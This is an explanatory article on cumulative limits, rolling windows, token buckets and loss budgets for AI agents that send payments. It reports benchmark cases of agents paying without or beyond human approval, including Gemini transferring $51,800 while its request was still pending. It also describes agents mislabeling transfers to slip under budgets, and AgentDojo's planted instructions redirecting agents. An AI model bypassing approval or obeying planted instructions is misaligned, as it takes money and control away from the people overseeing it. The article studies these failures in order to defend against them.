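# Cumulative limits, velocity caps and circuit breakers on AI agent transactions

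## Why checking each payment on its own does not limit the total

Cumulative limits, velocity caps and circuit breakers are controls on how much money an AI agent can move in total, over a day or over a few minutes. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions in other programs. The agents covered here use tools to send payments, issue refunds or commit a bank to lend. The usual first control on such an agent is an approval threshold, the amount above which a single transaction needs a person's approval. Because the threshold applies to each transaction separately, an agent with a $5,000 threshold could make ten payments of $4,900, moving $49,000 without anyone's approval.

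Banks and some of their customers disagree about whether AI agents should move money at all. In one week in October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents cannot move customers' money (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026). Some customers have given agents their login and password anyway. Banks typically flag and block those transactions, but an industry source told reporters that a bank cannot call them unauthorized if the customer shared the credentials (Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, 2026).

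Other firms give agents partial control over payments. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* says a customer's agent can open a business account, issue cards with spending limits and start transfers and wires "with your approval". The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* notes that, by default, the fintech company's agents cannot move money on their own authority. A person who approves every payment can at least track the total. Problems with the total start when a bank or business stops requiring approval for small payments.

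### How an agent releases a payment

A language model acts on the world by writing a tool call, which is text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a payee, an invoice number and an amount of $3,800. Other software receives the call and either runs it or doesn't. The Amazon Web Services tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* shows this with a refund tool. A gateway between the agent and the tool intercepts every call and checks it against a written rule that permits refunds below $1,000. The gateway allows a $500 refund and refuses a $2,000 one. The rule uses only the amount in the current call.

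Refusing a large payment can block a legitimate invoice, so many systems hold the call for a person to review instead. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works. When the model calls a tool that needs approval, the software records an approval request and saves the state of the agent's work instead of running the tool. Once someone approves or rejects the request, which may be much later, the same run resumes from where it paused. A system can use a threshold to decide which calls to pause. OpenRouter's *Human-in-the-Loop Tools for the Agent SDK* gives the example of a payment that proceeds automatically if it is under $100.

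Requiring a human to approve an AI agent's payments adapts an old banking practice called maker-checker approval, in which one person (the maker) creates a transaction and a second person (the checker) must approve it before it goes out. Here the agent is the maker and a human employee is still the checker. Kayhan's *Why Dual Approval Matters* (2024) recommends the practice to Citigroup's business customers, calling it dual approval. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, explains in its *Risk Management Manual of Examination Policies* (2004) that when two people take part in a transaction, the work of one serves as proof of the other's accuracy, and fraud becomes much less likely. FDIC examination guidance also recommends that customers' authorization lists limit the amount one individual may transfer, which is an approval threshold for humans.

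The pause for approval has to happen in software that the agent does not control. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four commercial models on simulated banking tasks, some of which required the agent to file a request in an approval queue and verify the grant before paying. On nine such tasks, 41 of the 255 attempts that made a payment broke the approval rule. In 31 of the 41, the agent had no prior approval. In another five, Google's Gemini 4 Argon paid more than the approved amount, and in the last five, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol paid $20.47 too little. In one attempt, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when the existing authorization covered only $43,650. Grok 4.7 had no violations in 67 attempts, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model. A gateway that holds the payment call until it is approved takes the decision away from the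 model.

### A $5,000 threshold and a $20,000 day

Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay its suppliers. Each agent may make payments of up to $5,000 without approval, and a person must approve anything larger. Each agent may also pay no more than $20,000 a day in total. This daily rule is a cumulative limit, which caps the total value of transactions within a stated period. *Provable Authority* (2026), which specifies a protocol for proving who may authorize what, uses similar amounts in an example. Its agent has limits of $5,000 and $25,000 and handles a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor. Payments above $25,000 require a second human approver.

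In one day, one of the agents pays four invoices of $4,800 each, $19,200 in all. A fifth invoice then arrives for $3,800. It is below the $5,000 approval threshold, but the cumulative limit blocks it because it would bring the day's total to $23,000. Without the cumulative limit, the fifth payment would go out, and so would any number of later payments under $5,000.

The same pair of rules can govern transactions that don't pay a supplier, such as refunds, fee waivers and credit line increases. A fee waiver gives up income the bank would have collected, and a credit line increase commits the bank to lend money that the customer may draw later or never. Credit line increases are the easiest to overlook because no balance changes on the day. But they raise the bank's exposure, which is the amount it could lose from transactions already released or promised. An agent authorized to raise any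 one line by $5,000 could raise forty lines in a morning and commit the bank to lend another $200,000.

### What changes when the maker is software

Human clerks working under per-transaction limits could also release sixty small payments whose total nobody had approved, but their slowness gives some protection. A clerk who releases a $5,000 payment every five minutes needs eight hours to send $480,000, during which a colleague may notice the payments or they may show up on a bank statement. An agent that releases one every five seconds sends the same amount in eight minutes. Singapore's central bank, in a paper written with financial firms, proposes runtime safeguards because agents act "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* puts it. Under the proposal, institutions would assess each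 action before it executes. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the proposal is not regulatory guidance.

The total depends on the number of agents as well as their speed. A company can start fifty copies of an agent about as easily as one, and fifty agents that each stay within a $20,000 daily limit can together send $1 million a day. Retries can also raise the total. When a payment system does not respond in time, a program will often send the request again, and if the first request went through, the supplier receives two payments, each under the threshold.

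Agents also tend to react alike. Two clerks who read the same misleading email may respond differently, and one of them may call to check. Copies of one model vary much less, and even different models can make the same mistake. On one fee-reconciliation task in Rupawalla's benchmark, 23 of 32 attempts across four models left the customer with the same wrong sum. A single bad instruction sent to fifty agents could therefore produce fifty similar payments within a minute, none of them large enough to need approval.

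### The argument, premise by premise

Checking each payment on its own cannot enforce a limit on total spending, however careful the agents are. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) compares two rules for the same transfer. One denies a transfer of more than 10 credits. The other denies a transfer if the team's spending over the past 24 hours, plus this transfer, would exceed the team's limit. Software can apply the first rule using the request alone, but the second also requires a record of earlier transfers.

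A check that receives only the current payment must give the same answer for identical payments, but the policy can require different answers. A $3,800 payment is fine on a day when the agent has already sent $10,000, since the total comes to $13,800. On the Tuesday above, when the agent had already sent $19,200, the same payment breaks the limit. The check must either approve both payments or reject both, so it gets one of them wrong.

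Making the check on each payment more accurate does not limit the total. A check that caught every forged invoice and every wrong payee would prevent real losses, but it would still give the genuine $3,800 invoice the same answer on both days, because the information needed to limit the total lies outside the individual payment.

Lowering the threshold delays a large total but does not prevent it. At $5,000 a payment, an agent passes $20,000 on its fifth payment; at $1,000, it does so on its twenty-first. If it makes one payment every five seconds, the lower threshold adds only eighty seconds. In general, *n* payments under a threshold *T* can add up to *n* × *T*, so the sum has no ceiling unless something also caps *n*, and that cap is itself a cumulative limit.

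A company could instead set the threshold at zero and send every payment to a person, as Bank of America would prefer for money leaving an account. That works if the person can see the running total. A checker who receives genuine invoices one at a time, without the total, has no more information than the gateway and will approve each one. Sending every payment to a person also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

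The third and best reply is that the payment software could attach the day's total to each request, so that the check compares $19,200 plus $3,800 with $20,000. But this is a cumulative limit, so it no longer checks each payment on its own. The attached total can also be out of date by the time the money moves if several agents draw on the same limit at once.

### Totals that nothing checks, and totals checked too early

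*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, September 2026) names and defines the general failure. A compositional policy violation is a workflow in which every step satisfies the policy for that step but the whole breaks the policy for the workflow. This can happen without an attacker or a bug. The paper argues for a new layer of monitoring, and three of its four authors list addresses at a company domain, runctrl.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in it. It offers definitions, worked cases and an architecture for a detector, but no experiments. It can therefore establish that such violations are possible, but not how often they occur or how many of them the detector would catch.

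Two of its four types concern totals. The simpler one is the cumulative sum violation. Suppose a policy lets a purchasing agent spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and caps total daily spending at $250. The agent makes three $90 purchases in a day. Each one passes, but together they come to $270, and nothing in the workflow computes that total. This can happen without any intent to evade the limits, unlike splitting, where someone divides one payment into several to keep each below a threshold.

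In the other type, a check on the total exists but runs too early. Kurady and colleagues call this threshold laundering, which is misleading because here too nobody has to be hiding anything. Their example comes from commercial insurance, where an account with more than $250,000 of losses over five years must go to a manager before the insurer quotes a price. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds a valid claim for $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the check has already run and the quote goes out automatically. A payments team could make the same mistake by totaling the day's batch at nine o'clock, finding $17,000 against the $20,000 limit, and adding a $4,500 freight invoice at ten without checking again.

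The two faults look the same in the accounts afterwards but need different repairs. If the check ran too early, the rule already exists and has to be applied again to the final figure just before committing. If no check on the total exists, someone has to build one, which means keeping a running sum and deciding which payments belong in it. This is harder when one supplier or customer appears under several names.

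Kurady and colleagues accept that running every check last works for a single quantity. They object that a workflow often limits several quantities that settle at different moments, so no single point in the workflow is late enough to check all of them. This objection has less force for the daily payment limit, which covers only one quantity. A check immediately before each release is late enough, provided that nothing else can change the total between the check and the release.

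The remaining two types concern the approval threshold more than totals. In authority creep, a policy sends any account with three or more exceptions to a senior reviewer, but a series of reasonable tidying steps reduces four exceptions to one before the rule applies, so the account skips senior review. In context collapse, each successive summary drops some detail, until a careful reviewer approves a file that retains only one of the five facts that mattered. Context collapse can also weaken the human half of maker-checker approval, because a person who approves a $12,000 payment from an agent's summary has checked only the summary, not the payment itself.

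### The controls that act on the total

Every control on the total depends on some record that a single payment does not carry. A cumulative limit needs the sum of transactions over a set period, called a window. A velocity cap restricts the number or value of transactions in a short time, such as ten payments a minute. An aggregation key is the attribute, such as the agent, payee or invoice, by which a system groups transactions before adding them up. A reservation sets aside part of a limit before a payment goes out, so that two agents cannot both spend the last $5,000. Duplicate detection looks for a second payment of the same debt, often using an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that makes repeating it harmless. A circuit breaker stops transactions automatically when a measured condition occurs, such as a sudden jump in refunds, until it is reset. A kill switch lets a person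 or a system stop an agent entirely, and only a person can restart it.

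## What a limit counts: money, number of payments, or loss that cannot be recovered

The $20,000 daily limit in the supplier example applies to the total amount of the payments. A bank could instead count the number of payments, the money that has left and not come back, or the loss it expects to be permanent. These quantities grow at different rates as an agent works, so two limits described as "$20,000 a day" can stop different payments.

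A limit can count the face value of payments, which is the amount written on each one, or the number of payments, which gives a $12 reimbursement the same weight as a $4,800 invoice. It can also count net value, which is face value minus refunds and returned transfers so far. A fourth option is residual loss, which is what stays lost after the payer has tried every available way to cancel, recall, refund or recover the payment. Software can read face value, count and returns from its own records. Nobody knows the residual loss when the agent asks to pay, so a limit on it has to rely on an estimate.

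### A draft, a card payment and an instant transfer

Suppose an agent schedules a $4,000 supplier payment for Friday that the company can still cancel. The payment puts nothing at risk until the cancellation window closes, which can happen earlier than the payer expects. The payments company Plaid accepts cancellations only until it submits a transfer to the network (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ActWithin*). The recipient of a paper check may still be able to deposit it after the payer cancels the payment, unless the bank separately stops the check. State auditors traced a duplicate payment of $544 at the City University of New York to a check that someone cashed before the university had placed a stop on it.

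The second payment goes on a card. The card issuer first authorizes the purchase and holds the money, and the merchant later captures the payment and takes the money. According to the documentation of Stripe, a payments company that lets businesses issue cards, capture usually follows within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. Spending controls apply only to the authorization, and a capture of an approved authorization always succeeds. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* notes that tips and fees that arrive later can push a card past its limit. So even the face value of a card payment may not be final when it is checked against the limit. The company that paid can still ask the merchant for a refund, or dispute the charge if the goods never arrive.

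The third is an instant transfer. The United States has two instant networks, the Federal Reserve's FedNow and The Clearing House's RTP. Both settle in seconds, carry up to $10 million per payment and require the receiving bank to make the money available immediately. Neither supports reversals, as Lead Bank tells its customers, so a sender who made a mistake can only ask for the money back. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024), the receiving bank may return all of the money, part of it or none. The guidelines give the bank up to ten business days to give a final answer if it needs to investigate.

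The table follows the three payments for a week. The outcomes and the estimates are hypothetical.

| A $4,000 payment | Face value | Count | Net value after a week | Residual loss estimated at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, canceled on Thursday | $4,000 | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| Card purchase, merchant refunds $3,000 | $4,000 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Instant transfer, receiving bank refuses to return it | $4,000 | 1 | $4,000 | $3,600 |
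| Total | $12,000 | 3 | $5,000 | $5,100 |

A $10,000 limit on face value blocks whichever payment comes last. If the agent creates the draft last, the limit blocks the one payment the company could have taken back, after allowing the instant transfer. A $10,000 limit on residual loss allows all three payments. A limit on net value has the same effect that morning as one on face value, because no money has come back yet, and it frees up room only as refunds arrive.

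Residual loss also depends on whose loss is counted. In the EU, customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to credit-transfer fraud in 2024, according to a December 2025 report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. According to PwC Legal's summary of the report, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses, although the share ranged from 12% to over 87% between countries. A customer setting a limit would therefore count transfers more heavily than card payments, while a bank that reimburses card fraud has reason to worry about cards too. These figures cover fraud, and losses from an agent's mistaken payments may be divided differently between customer and bank.

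The limits available to banks and card issuers today tend to use face value, number of payments, or both. FedNow lets a bank reject an account's outgoing payments once they pass a set number or a set dollar total within a chosen period. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) assign a separate rejection code to each limit, so the sending bank can tell which one stopped the payment. Banks can set different thresholds for, say, new individual account holders and established businesses, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* (2025). Solaris' *Card spending controls* gives the example of a card limited to €1,000 or five transactions an hour at one category of merchant. Stripe's spending limits count amounts only.

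### Charging each payment for its likely loss

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a limit on residual loss that software can check before each payment. The scheme covers any action with lasting external effects, including deleting data, but the paper's worked example is purchasing.

Each payment *e* gets a charge, *c*(*e*), equal to its residual loss over a set period. Because that loss is uncertain, the software uses a quantile, *c*<sub>γ</sub>(*e*). With γ at 0.95, the loss will be no more than the charge in 95 cases out of 100. If a company usually recovers most of a $10,000 purchase but loses $5,200 in the 95th-percentile case, the charge is $5,200.

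Each company, or "tenant", has a budget *B* for a given window, and a payment may go out only if

reserved charges + committed charges + *c*<sub>γ</sub>(*e*) ≤ *B*.

Committed charges are for payments that have gone out, and reserved charges are for payments the system has admitted but not completed. Suppose a $250,000 budget has $200,000 committed and $46,000 reserved. A $10,000 purchase at the rate above carries a charge of $5,200 and would bring the total to $251,200, so the software refuses it. A $7,500 purchase carries a charge of $3,900 and brings the total to $249,900, so it goes through. The software repeats the test for the agent, its workflow and the whole company, and failing any one of the three stops the payment.

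A registry determines the type of each payment from the tool that made the call and the system that will receive it. A separate pricing service sets the rate for that type, so the agent never supplies its own charge. If the registry cannot identify the type, it applies the highest rate among the types that fit. If agents classified their own payments, one that an attacker had taken over could describe a final transfer as refundable and get the lower rate.

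Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* (2026), on military AI agents, had already used the name "irreversibility budget" for a proposal that scores each action between 0 and 1, keeps a running total and requires a human to authorize the agent again when the total reaches a set level. Mohammadi objects that simple addition suits a few actions under human supervision better than many agents acting at once. Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026) borrows from insurance. It prices each action against a safe alternative that a contract fixes in advance, and lets the action run only if the price fits within a shrinking reserve. That reserve covers one agent's sequence of actions, whereas Mohammadi's covers every agent in the company.

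### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Mohammadi tested the budget on a simulated company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000 and has a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a trading day. The simulation runs for 1,000 time steps, and in a normal step each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase. A supplier's price alert then makes buying sensible for every agent, and the chance rises to 5% for 50 steps. The fleet proposes about 24 purchases outside this burst and 125 during it. The median purchase is about $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of a purchase on average, with random variation.

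In one version, the software checks each purchase only against the $50,000 cap and the agent's own rate limit. In the other, it also counts 52% of each purchase, the 95th percentile of its loss, against a shared $250,000 budget. Mohammadi ran each version 300 times.

The per-purchase checks approved every purchase, and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, losing an average of about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerated amount. The shared budget prevented any overrun in 300 runs by refusing most of the purchases in the burst. From those runs, the study estimates with 95% confidence that the chance of an overrun under the shared budget is at most 1.3%.

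The gap widened as the fleet grew. The per-purchase checks kept the total within the tolerance at ten agents, but let through 9.7 times the tolerance at 200 agents and 48 times at 1,000. These figures follow almost entirely from the set-up, because demand in the simulation rises in proportion to the number of agents while the tolerance stays at $250,000. Twenty times as many agents therefore turn 2.4 times the tolerance into 48 times. By the same proportion, the total passes the tolerance at about 21 agents. The 48 shows the effect of adding agents without changing anything else, and is weak evidence of how real purchasing agents behave.

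Under the budget, actual losses came to only 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size, because the software charged 52 cents for each purchase and purchases lost 25 cents on average. Charging the 95th-percentile loss is right for a single purchase that might go badly. Across dozens of unrelated purchases, good and bad outcomes balance out, so adding up the individual 95th percentiles overstates the total loss. This leaves a safety margin of about half the budget, and the company forgoes purchases that would have fit within its tolerance.

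### When the charge is wrong

Charging each type of payment its own rate against a budget is worthwhile if the rates are right. On a mix of refundable and final payments, a budget that did this let through 1.8 times the value that a face-value cap did. A face-value cap of $250,000 stops after $250,000 of payments, while a $250,000 budget that charges 52 cents on the dollar has room for about $481,000. The typed budget also let through 1.7 times as much as the best cap that used a single rate for every type. The advantage fell to 1.2 times as Mohammadi made the types more alike, so a company that sends all its payments by instant transfer has little to gain.

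Setting the rate too low does more damage than setting it too high. When the software charged half the correct rate, the company went over its tolerance in 32% of runs. At 26 cents on the dollar, a full $250,000 budget allows about $962,000 of purchases. These lose $240,000 on average, and ordinary bad luck can add the $10,000 needed to reach the limit. The problem does not show in the ledger, because the charges still add up to less than $250,000. When the software charged four times the correct rate, only 5% of the proposed value went through, but someone would notice that within the hour. Mohammadi concludes that a company unsure of its rates should err on the high side.

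Wrong labels were worse than wrong rates. When several agents colluded and falsely labeled their transfers as refundable, $1.0 million went through and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry is meant to prevent this mislabeling, so the result measures what a company could lose if its registry fails.

The hardest case involves no dishonesty. Suppose the event that sets off the burst also makes purchases harder to recover, so that the company gets back 25% instead of 75%. Each purchase now loses an average of 75 cents on the dollar but is still charged to the budget at 52 cents. If such purchases filled the budget, the company would lose about $361,000. In the simulation, the company went over budget in 59% of runs. Raising the charge rate when the burst begins solves the problem only if the software reacts almost immediately. With a delay of five steps in a 50-step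 burst, the company still went over in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten steps the correction did no good.

To see how often this might happen to real agents, Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents, τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in what agents read. In τ-bench, the irreversible action an agent took depended far more on the task than on the particular run. In AgentDojo, a planted instruction produced the same outside action in an average of 84% of the runs that met it, and never in fewer than 48%. This is good evidence that agents reading the same thing tend to do the same thing. It doesn't show that their losses become harder to recover at the same moment, which is what broke the charges in the simulation. Only records of actual refunds and recalls could settle that, and the simulated recovery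 rates were not based on such records.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

In finance, the 95th-percentile charge is called value-at-risk. It is the least a portfolio can lose in the worst 5% of cases, though Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) complain in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that people often describe it as the most. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those cases.

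The difference between value-at-risk and expected shortfall matters for payments that are usually recovered in full but occasionally lost entirely. Suppose a $10,000 transfer has a 96% chance of full recovery and a 4% chance of none. Its value-at-risk at the 95% level is zero, so a budget using that measure would allow any number of these transfers, even though 100 of them would lose $40,000 on average. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Four in five of those cases lose the full $10,000, so expected shortfall is $8,000 per transfer, and a $250,000 budget using that measure would allow only 31 transfers.

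A budget adds up charges, so it needs a risk measure for which the sum of the parts' risks is never less than the risk of the whole. Value-at-risk lacks this property, called subadditivity, as Acerbi and his co-authors show with two bonds worth 98.9 each. Each bond has a 3% chance of paying 70 and a 2% chance of paying 90, and otherwise pays 100. The two never default together. Each bond's value-at-risk is 8.9, so a ledger would record 17.8 for the two, but the value-at-risk of holding both is 27.8. Each bond's expected shortfall is 20.9, and the sum of 41.8 covers the pair's 27.8. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) describes expected shortfall as the smallest measure of its well-behaved class that never falls below value-at-risk, so switching to it adds no more caution than necessary.

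Mohammadi used value-at-risk because people who run such systems know it and it takes little computation to simulate, but says the study does not show it to be the right choice. The budget would work the same way with expected shortfall. Changing the measure would not have helped in the runs where recovery collapsed, because any measure computed from calm days is too low on the others. For the simulated purchases on ordinary days, expected shortfall is about 60 cents on the dollar, well below the 75 cents that purchases lost during the bad burst.

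*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that expected shortfall is not automatically consistent over time when software applies it to one payment after another. A rule that accepts a day's plan in the morning can reject the rest of the same plan at noon, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The paper calls for a measure designed for decisions in sequence. That is probably more complex than a payments team needs for a single daily limit, and a conservative fixed rate for each type of payment would provide most of the benefit.

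### Capping the number of payments instead of the amount

Counting payments is the crudest option when payment sizes are unpredictable, but *ActWithin* (November 2026) identifies a case where it works better than counting money. A company leaves an agent with four payouts to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. For each payout, the company approves the original recipient and one alternative in case of a correction, and it allows at most one correction in the batch. It then decides to correct the 12-unit payout. The payments fall due before the payment system can verify which version of the batch is current, and by then an attacker controls the agent. The attacker can pay any approved recipient, but no one else.

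The company could enforce "at most one correction" by capping the total that goes to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 units to let the legitimate correction through. With a cap of 12, the attacker can misdirect all 24 units by paying the 12 units to the old recipient, which is now wrong, and sending all three 4-unit payouts to their alternatives, which are also wrong and together use exactly 12 units. If the company instead allows one payment of any size to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect the 12 units and only one of the 4-unit payouts, 16 units in all.

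No rule can keep the loss below 16 units without blocking something the company approved. An attacker could carry out a different approved version, the one that corrects the second payout and leaves the first alone. That version sends 12 units and 4 units to the wrong places, and its payments look the same to the payment system as normal ones.

Zheng and colleagues prove the general formula for batches in which a correction changes the recipient but not the amount. Let *q* be the number of corrections the company allows and *H* the sum of the *q* largest payouts. The tightest amount cap exposes *H* plus the largest group of remaining payouts that fits within *H*. The count limit exposes *H* plus the next *q* largest payouts. In this example, the amount cap exposes 12 + 12 = 24, and the count limit exposes 12 + 4 = 16.

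The two limits perform equally when all the payouts are the same size, because a cap with room for one payout then has room for only one. They also perform equally when the company allows no corrections, or when it allows corrections to at least half the batch, because an attacker can then misdirect everything under either rule. The 12, 4, 4, 4 batch is the most favorable example possible for four payouts and one correction, since the proofs limit the improvement to one third, which is the reduction from 24 to 16.

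The gains were smaller on other amounts. Zheng and colleagues built batches from 356,613 simulated bank transactions that IBM published for research on money laundering. In batches of 16 to 64, with a quarter of the payouts open to correction, the count lowered the worst-case misdirected total by 16% to 17%. On 1,980 payment amounts from a second set of test scenarios, it lowered the total by 10% to 13%. With only one correction allowed, which seems the likelier policy, the gain on IBM's amounts was 2.6% for batches of 32 and 1.3% for batches of 64. When the researchers kept the second set's payments in their original sequences instead of regrouping them, the gain was 2.7%. They widened the range of batch sizes and correction limits after early results were small, and they call the study exploratory. The transactions are simulated and the corrections are constructed, so these percentages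 don't predict what a particular company would save.

Three of the four authors list an affiliation with FluxA, whose *A Co-wallet for AI Agents* advertises a wallet that lets agents pay within a budget the owner has approved. They have a commercial interest in such controls, but they report in full the results where their system only tied or gained little, and they note that a correctly configured ordinary payment counter does as well as their system.

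Their result is consistent with Mohammadi's warning that counting treats a trivial payment and a ruinous one alike. Counting works in the batch because the company fixed every amount in advance, so the agent cannot make its one correction larger. An agent that chooses its own amounts could use a quota of one on an enormous payment, so the company would also need a money limit. The 16 and 24 are face values that don't subtract what the company might recover, so a misdirected card payment counts as much as a misdirected instant transfer of the same amount. Where the payment system can check before the deadline which version of the batch is current, Zheng and colleagues recommend that check because it reduces the misdirected total to zero.

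## Daily limits, rolling limits and velocity caps

A limit on face value, number of payments or estimated loss must specify how payments add up over time. It can total the payments made in a calendar day or in the last 24 hours, or deduct each payment from an allowance that refills continuously. A bank could describe any of these as "$20,000 a day", but some let an agent send $40,000 within 24 hours. The examples here count face value and let the agent send up to $5,000 per payment without approval.

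### Calendar days

A fixed window has a set start and end, such as midnight to midnight. The software stores a running total *S* and the date it belongs to. When the agent asks to pay an amount *a*, the software first resets *S* to zero if the date has changed. It then allows the payment only if

*S* + *a* ≤ *L*,

where *L* is the limit, and adds *a* to *S*.

This limits spending to $20,000 per calendar day, but not in every 24-hour period. If an agent sends eight payments of $5,000, five seconds apart, starting 20 seconds before midnight, four count toward each day's limit. The software allows all eight, and $40,000 leaves in 35 seconds. An attacker who controls the agent could do this deliberately, or it could happen by accident when a batch of invoices started late in the evening runs past midnight.

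The excess is proportionally smaller over longer periods. Any period of *n* × 24 hours overlaps at most *n* + 1 calendar days, so the total cannot exceed (*n* + 1) × *L*. With a daily limit *L* of $20,000, the maximum over a week is $160,000 instead of $140,000.

### The last 24 hours

A rolling window moves with the clock. The software logs the amount and time of each payment. For each new request, it adds up the payments from the previous 24 hours and allows the request only if that sum plus the new payment is at most the limit. With a limit of $20,000, no 24-hour period can contain more than $20,000 in payments, whenever it starts.

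A rolling limit sometimes delays legitimate payments longer than a calendar limit does. Suppose the agent pays the four $4,800 invoices from the earlier example on Tuesday, at 10 a.m., noon, 2 p.m. and 4 p.m., and the $3,800 invoice arrives at 5 p.m. Both limits refuse it. The calendar limit would allow it at midnight, but the rolling limit would not allow it until 10 a.m. on Wednesday, when the first $4,800 drops out of the sum.

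A rolling limit does not slow a burst, so four $5,000 payments can still go out in 15 seconds. AESP, a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, uses a rolling 24-hour limit and can also restrict an agent to certain hours. Wang (2026) warns in *AESP* that an attacker could queue payments for the moment those hours begin and spend the rest of the daily budget within seconds.

### Token buckets

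A token bucket limits bursts and the longer total with one rule. The bucket holds an allowance of up to *B* dollars and refills at *r* dollars an hour. If *x* was the level after the last request and *h* hours have passed, the level now is

min(*B*, *x* + *r* × *h*).

The software allows a payment if its amount is no more than the bucket's current level, then subtracts the amount from that level. In any period of *t* hours, the agent can spend at most *B* + *rt*, because the bucket holds no more than *B* at the start and no more than *rt* flows in.

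A bucket that holds $8,000 and refills at $500 an hour lets an agent send at most $8,000 + 24 × $500 = $20,000 in 24 hours. The agent can send that much only if the bucket starts full, and an empty bucket takes 16 hours to fill. An easy mistake is to set both the capacity and the daily refill to the full daily limit. A $20,000 bucket that refills at $20,000 a day allows $40,000 in 24 hours, as much as the calendar limit does.

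| Limit | Most in one minute | Most in 24 hours | Most in 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 per calendar day | $40,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| $20,000 in any 24 hours | $20,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Bucket of $8,000, refilled at $500 an hour | $8,008 | $20,000 | $92,000 |

The bucket blocks more of the company's ordinary payments. On the Tuesday above, it covers the 10 a.m. invoice and falls to $3,200. By noon it has refilled to $4,200, which is too little for the second invoice. It covers the third at 2 p.m. but then has too little for the last two, so only $9,600 goes out that day. A company could shrink the bucket and refill it faster, but a bucket smaller than $5,000 would never allow a $5,000 payment. With a $5,000 bucket, a refill of $625 an hour keeps the 24-hour maximum at $20,000.

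Any of these three rules can also apply over a few minutes, as a velocity cap. Many velocity caps limit the number of payments but not their value, so a cap of ten a minute still allows $50,000 a minute at $5,000 each. If the software resets the count at the start of each minute, an agent can send 20 payments within a few seconds, ten just before the reset and ten just after. A cap on the number of payments works better against a faulty agent that issues thousands of $3 refunds, because it stops the agent long before the total looks unusual.

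### What an exact log costs

An exact rolling limit has to keep the time and amount of every payment for 24 hours, which takes about 16 bytes per payment. An agent that pays every five seconds makes 17,280 payments a day, so its log takes about 276 kilobytes. Those payments would have to average about $1.16 or less to stay within $20,000, so most agents would need far less memory. For a bank with 10 million customers who each make 20 payments a day, the log takes 3.2 gigabytes, or 96 gigabytes if the window is 30 days. A fixed window or a token bucket needs only two numbers per customer, or about 160 megabytes for the same bank.

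Engineers can save memory by approximating the rolling total. One method stores only today's total and yesterday's, and assumes that yesterday's payments were spread evenly through the day. At 6 a.m., 18 of yesterday's 24 hours still fall within the last 24 hours, so the software adds 75% of yesterday's total to today's. Just after midnight it still counts nearly all of yesterday's total, which prevents the midnight burst.

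The estimate is wrong whenever the payments were not evenly spread. Suppose the agent sent $20,000 at 11 p.m. on Tuesday. At 6 a.m. on Wednesday the software counts $15,000 and allows another $5,000, although the true 24-hour total is already at the limit. By 10:59 p.m. on Wednesday the agent could have sent another $19,153, for a total of $39,153 in under 24 hours. The estimate can also be too high. If the agent sent the $20,000 at 12:30 a.m. on Tuesday, the true total at 6 a.m. on Wednesday is zero, but the software still counts $15,000 and blocks a $6,000 payment that a person has approved.

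Hourly totals are safer if the software counts all of the oldest hour, even when only part of it falls within the last 24 hours. At 10:30 a.m., for example, the last 24 hours include only half of yesterday's 10 o'clock hour. If the software leaves that hour out, an agent that sent $20,000 at 10:59 a.m. yesterday can send another $20,000 at 10 a.m. today. If it counts the whole hour, no 24-hour period exceeds the limit, and the only drawback is that a payment stays in the total for up to an hour too long. This method requires storing 25 hourly totals per customer.

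Approximate counters suit web servers that receive millions of requests a second. Payments are far less frequent, and a bank already records each one, so an exact log is usually better for a money limit.

### Short windows for bursts, long windows for slow campaigns

An attacker who takes $19,000 a day stays under a $20,000 daily limit and has $570,000 after 30 days. Adding a limit of $60,000 in any seven days would cap the 30-day loss at $300,000, because five seven-day periods cover 30 days. A limit of $150,000 in any 30 days would halve that. On its own, the 30-day limit would not stop a burst, because an agent could spend all $150,000 in two and a half minutes. Mohammadi's general rule is that short windows limit bursts and longer ones limit campaigns.

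A longer limit has an effect only if it is lower than the total the shorter limit already allows over the same period. With a rolling limit of $20,000 a day, a weekly limit of $140,000 or more never blocks anything. A weekly limit of $20,000 would let one busy day use up the whole week's allowance.

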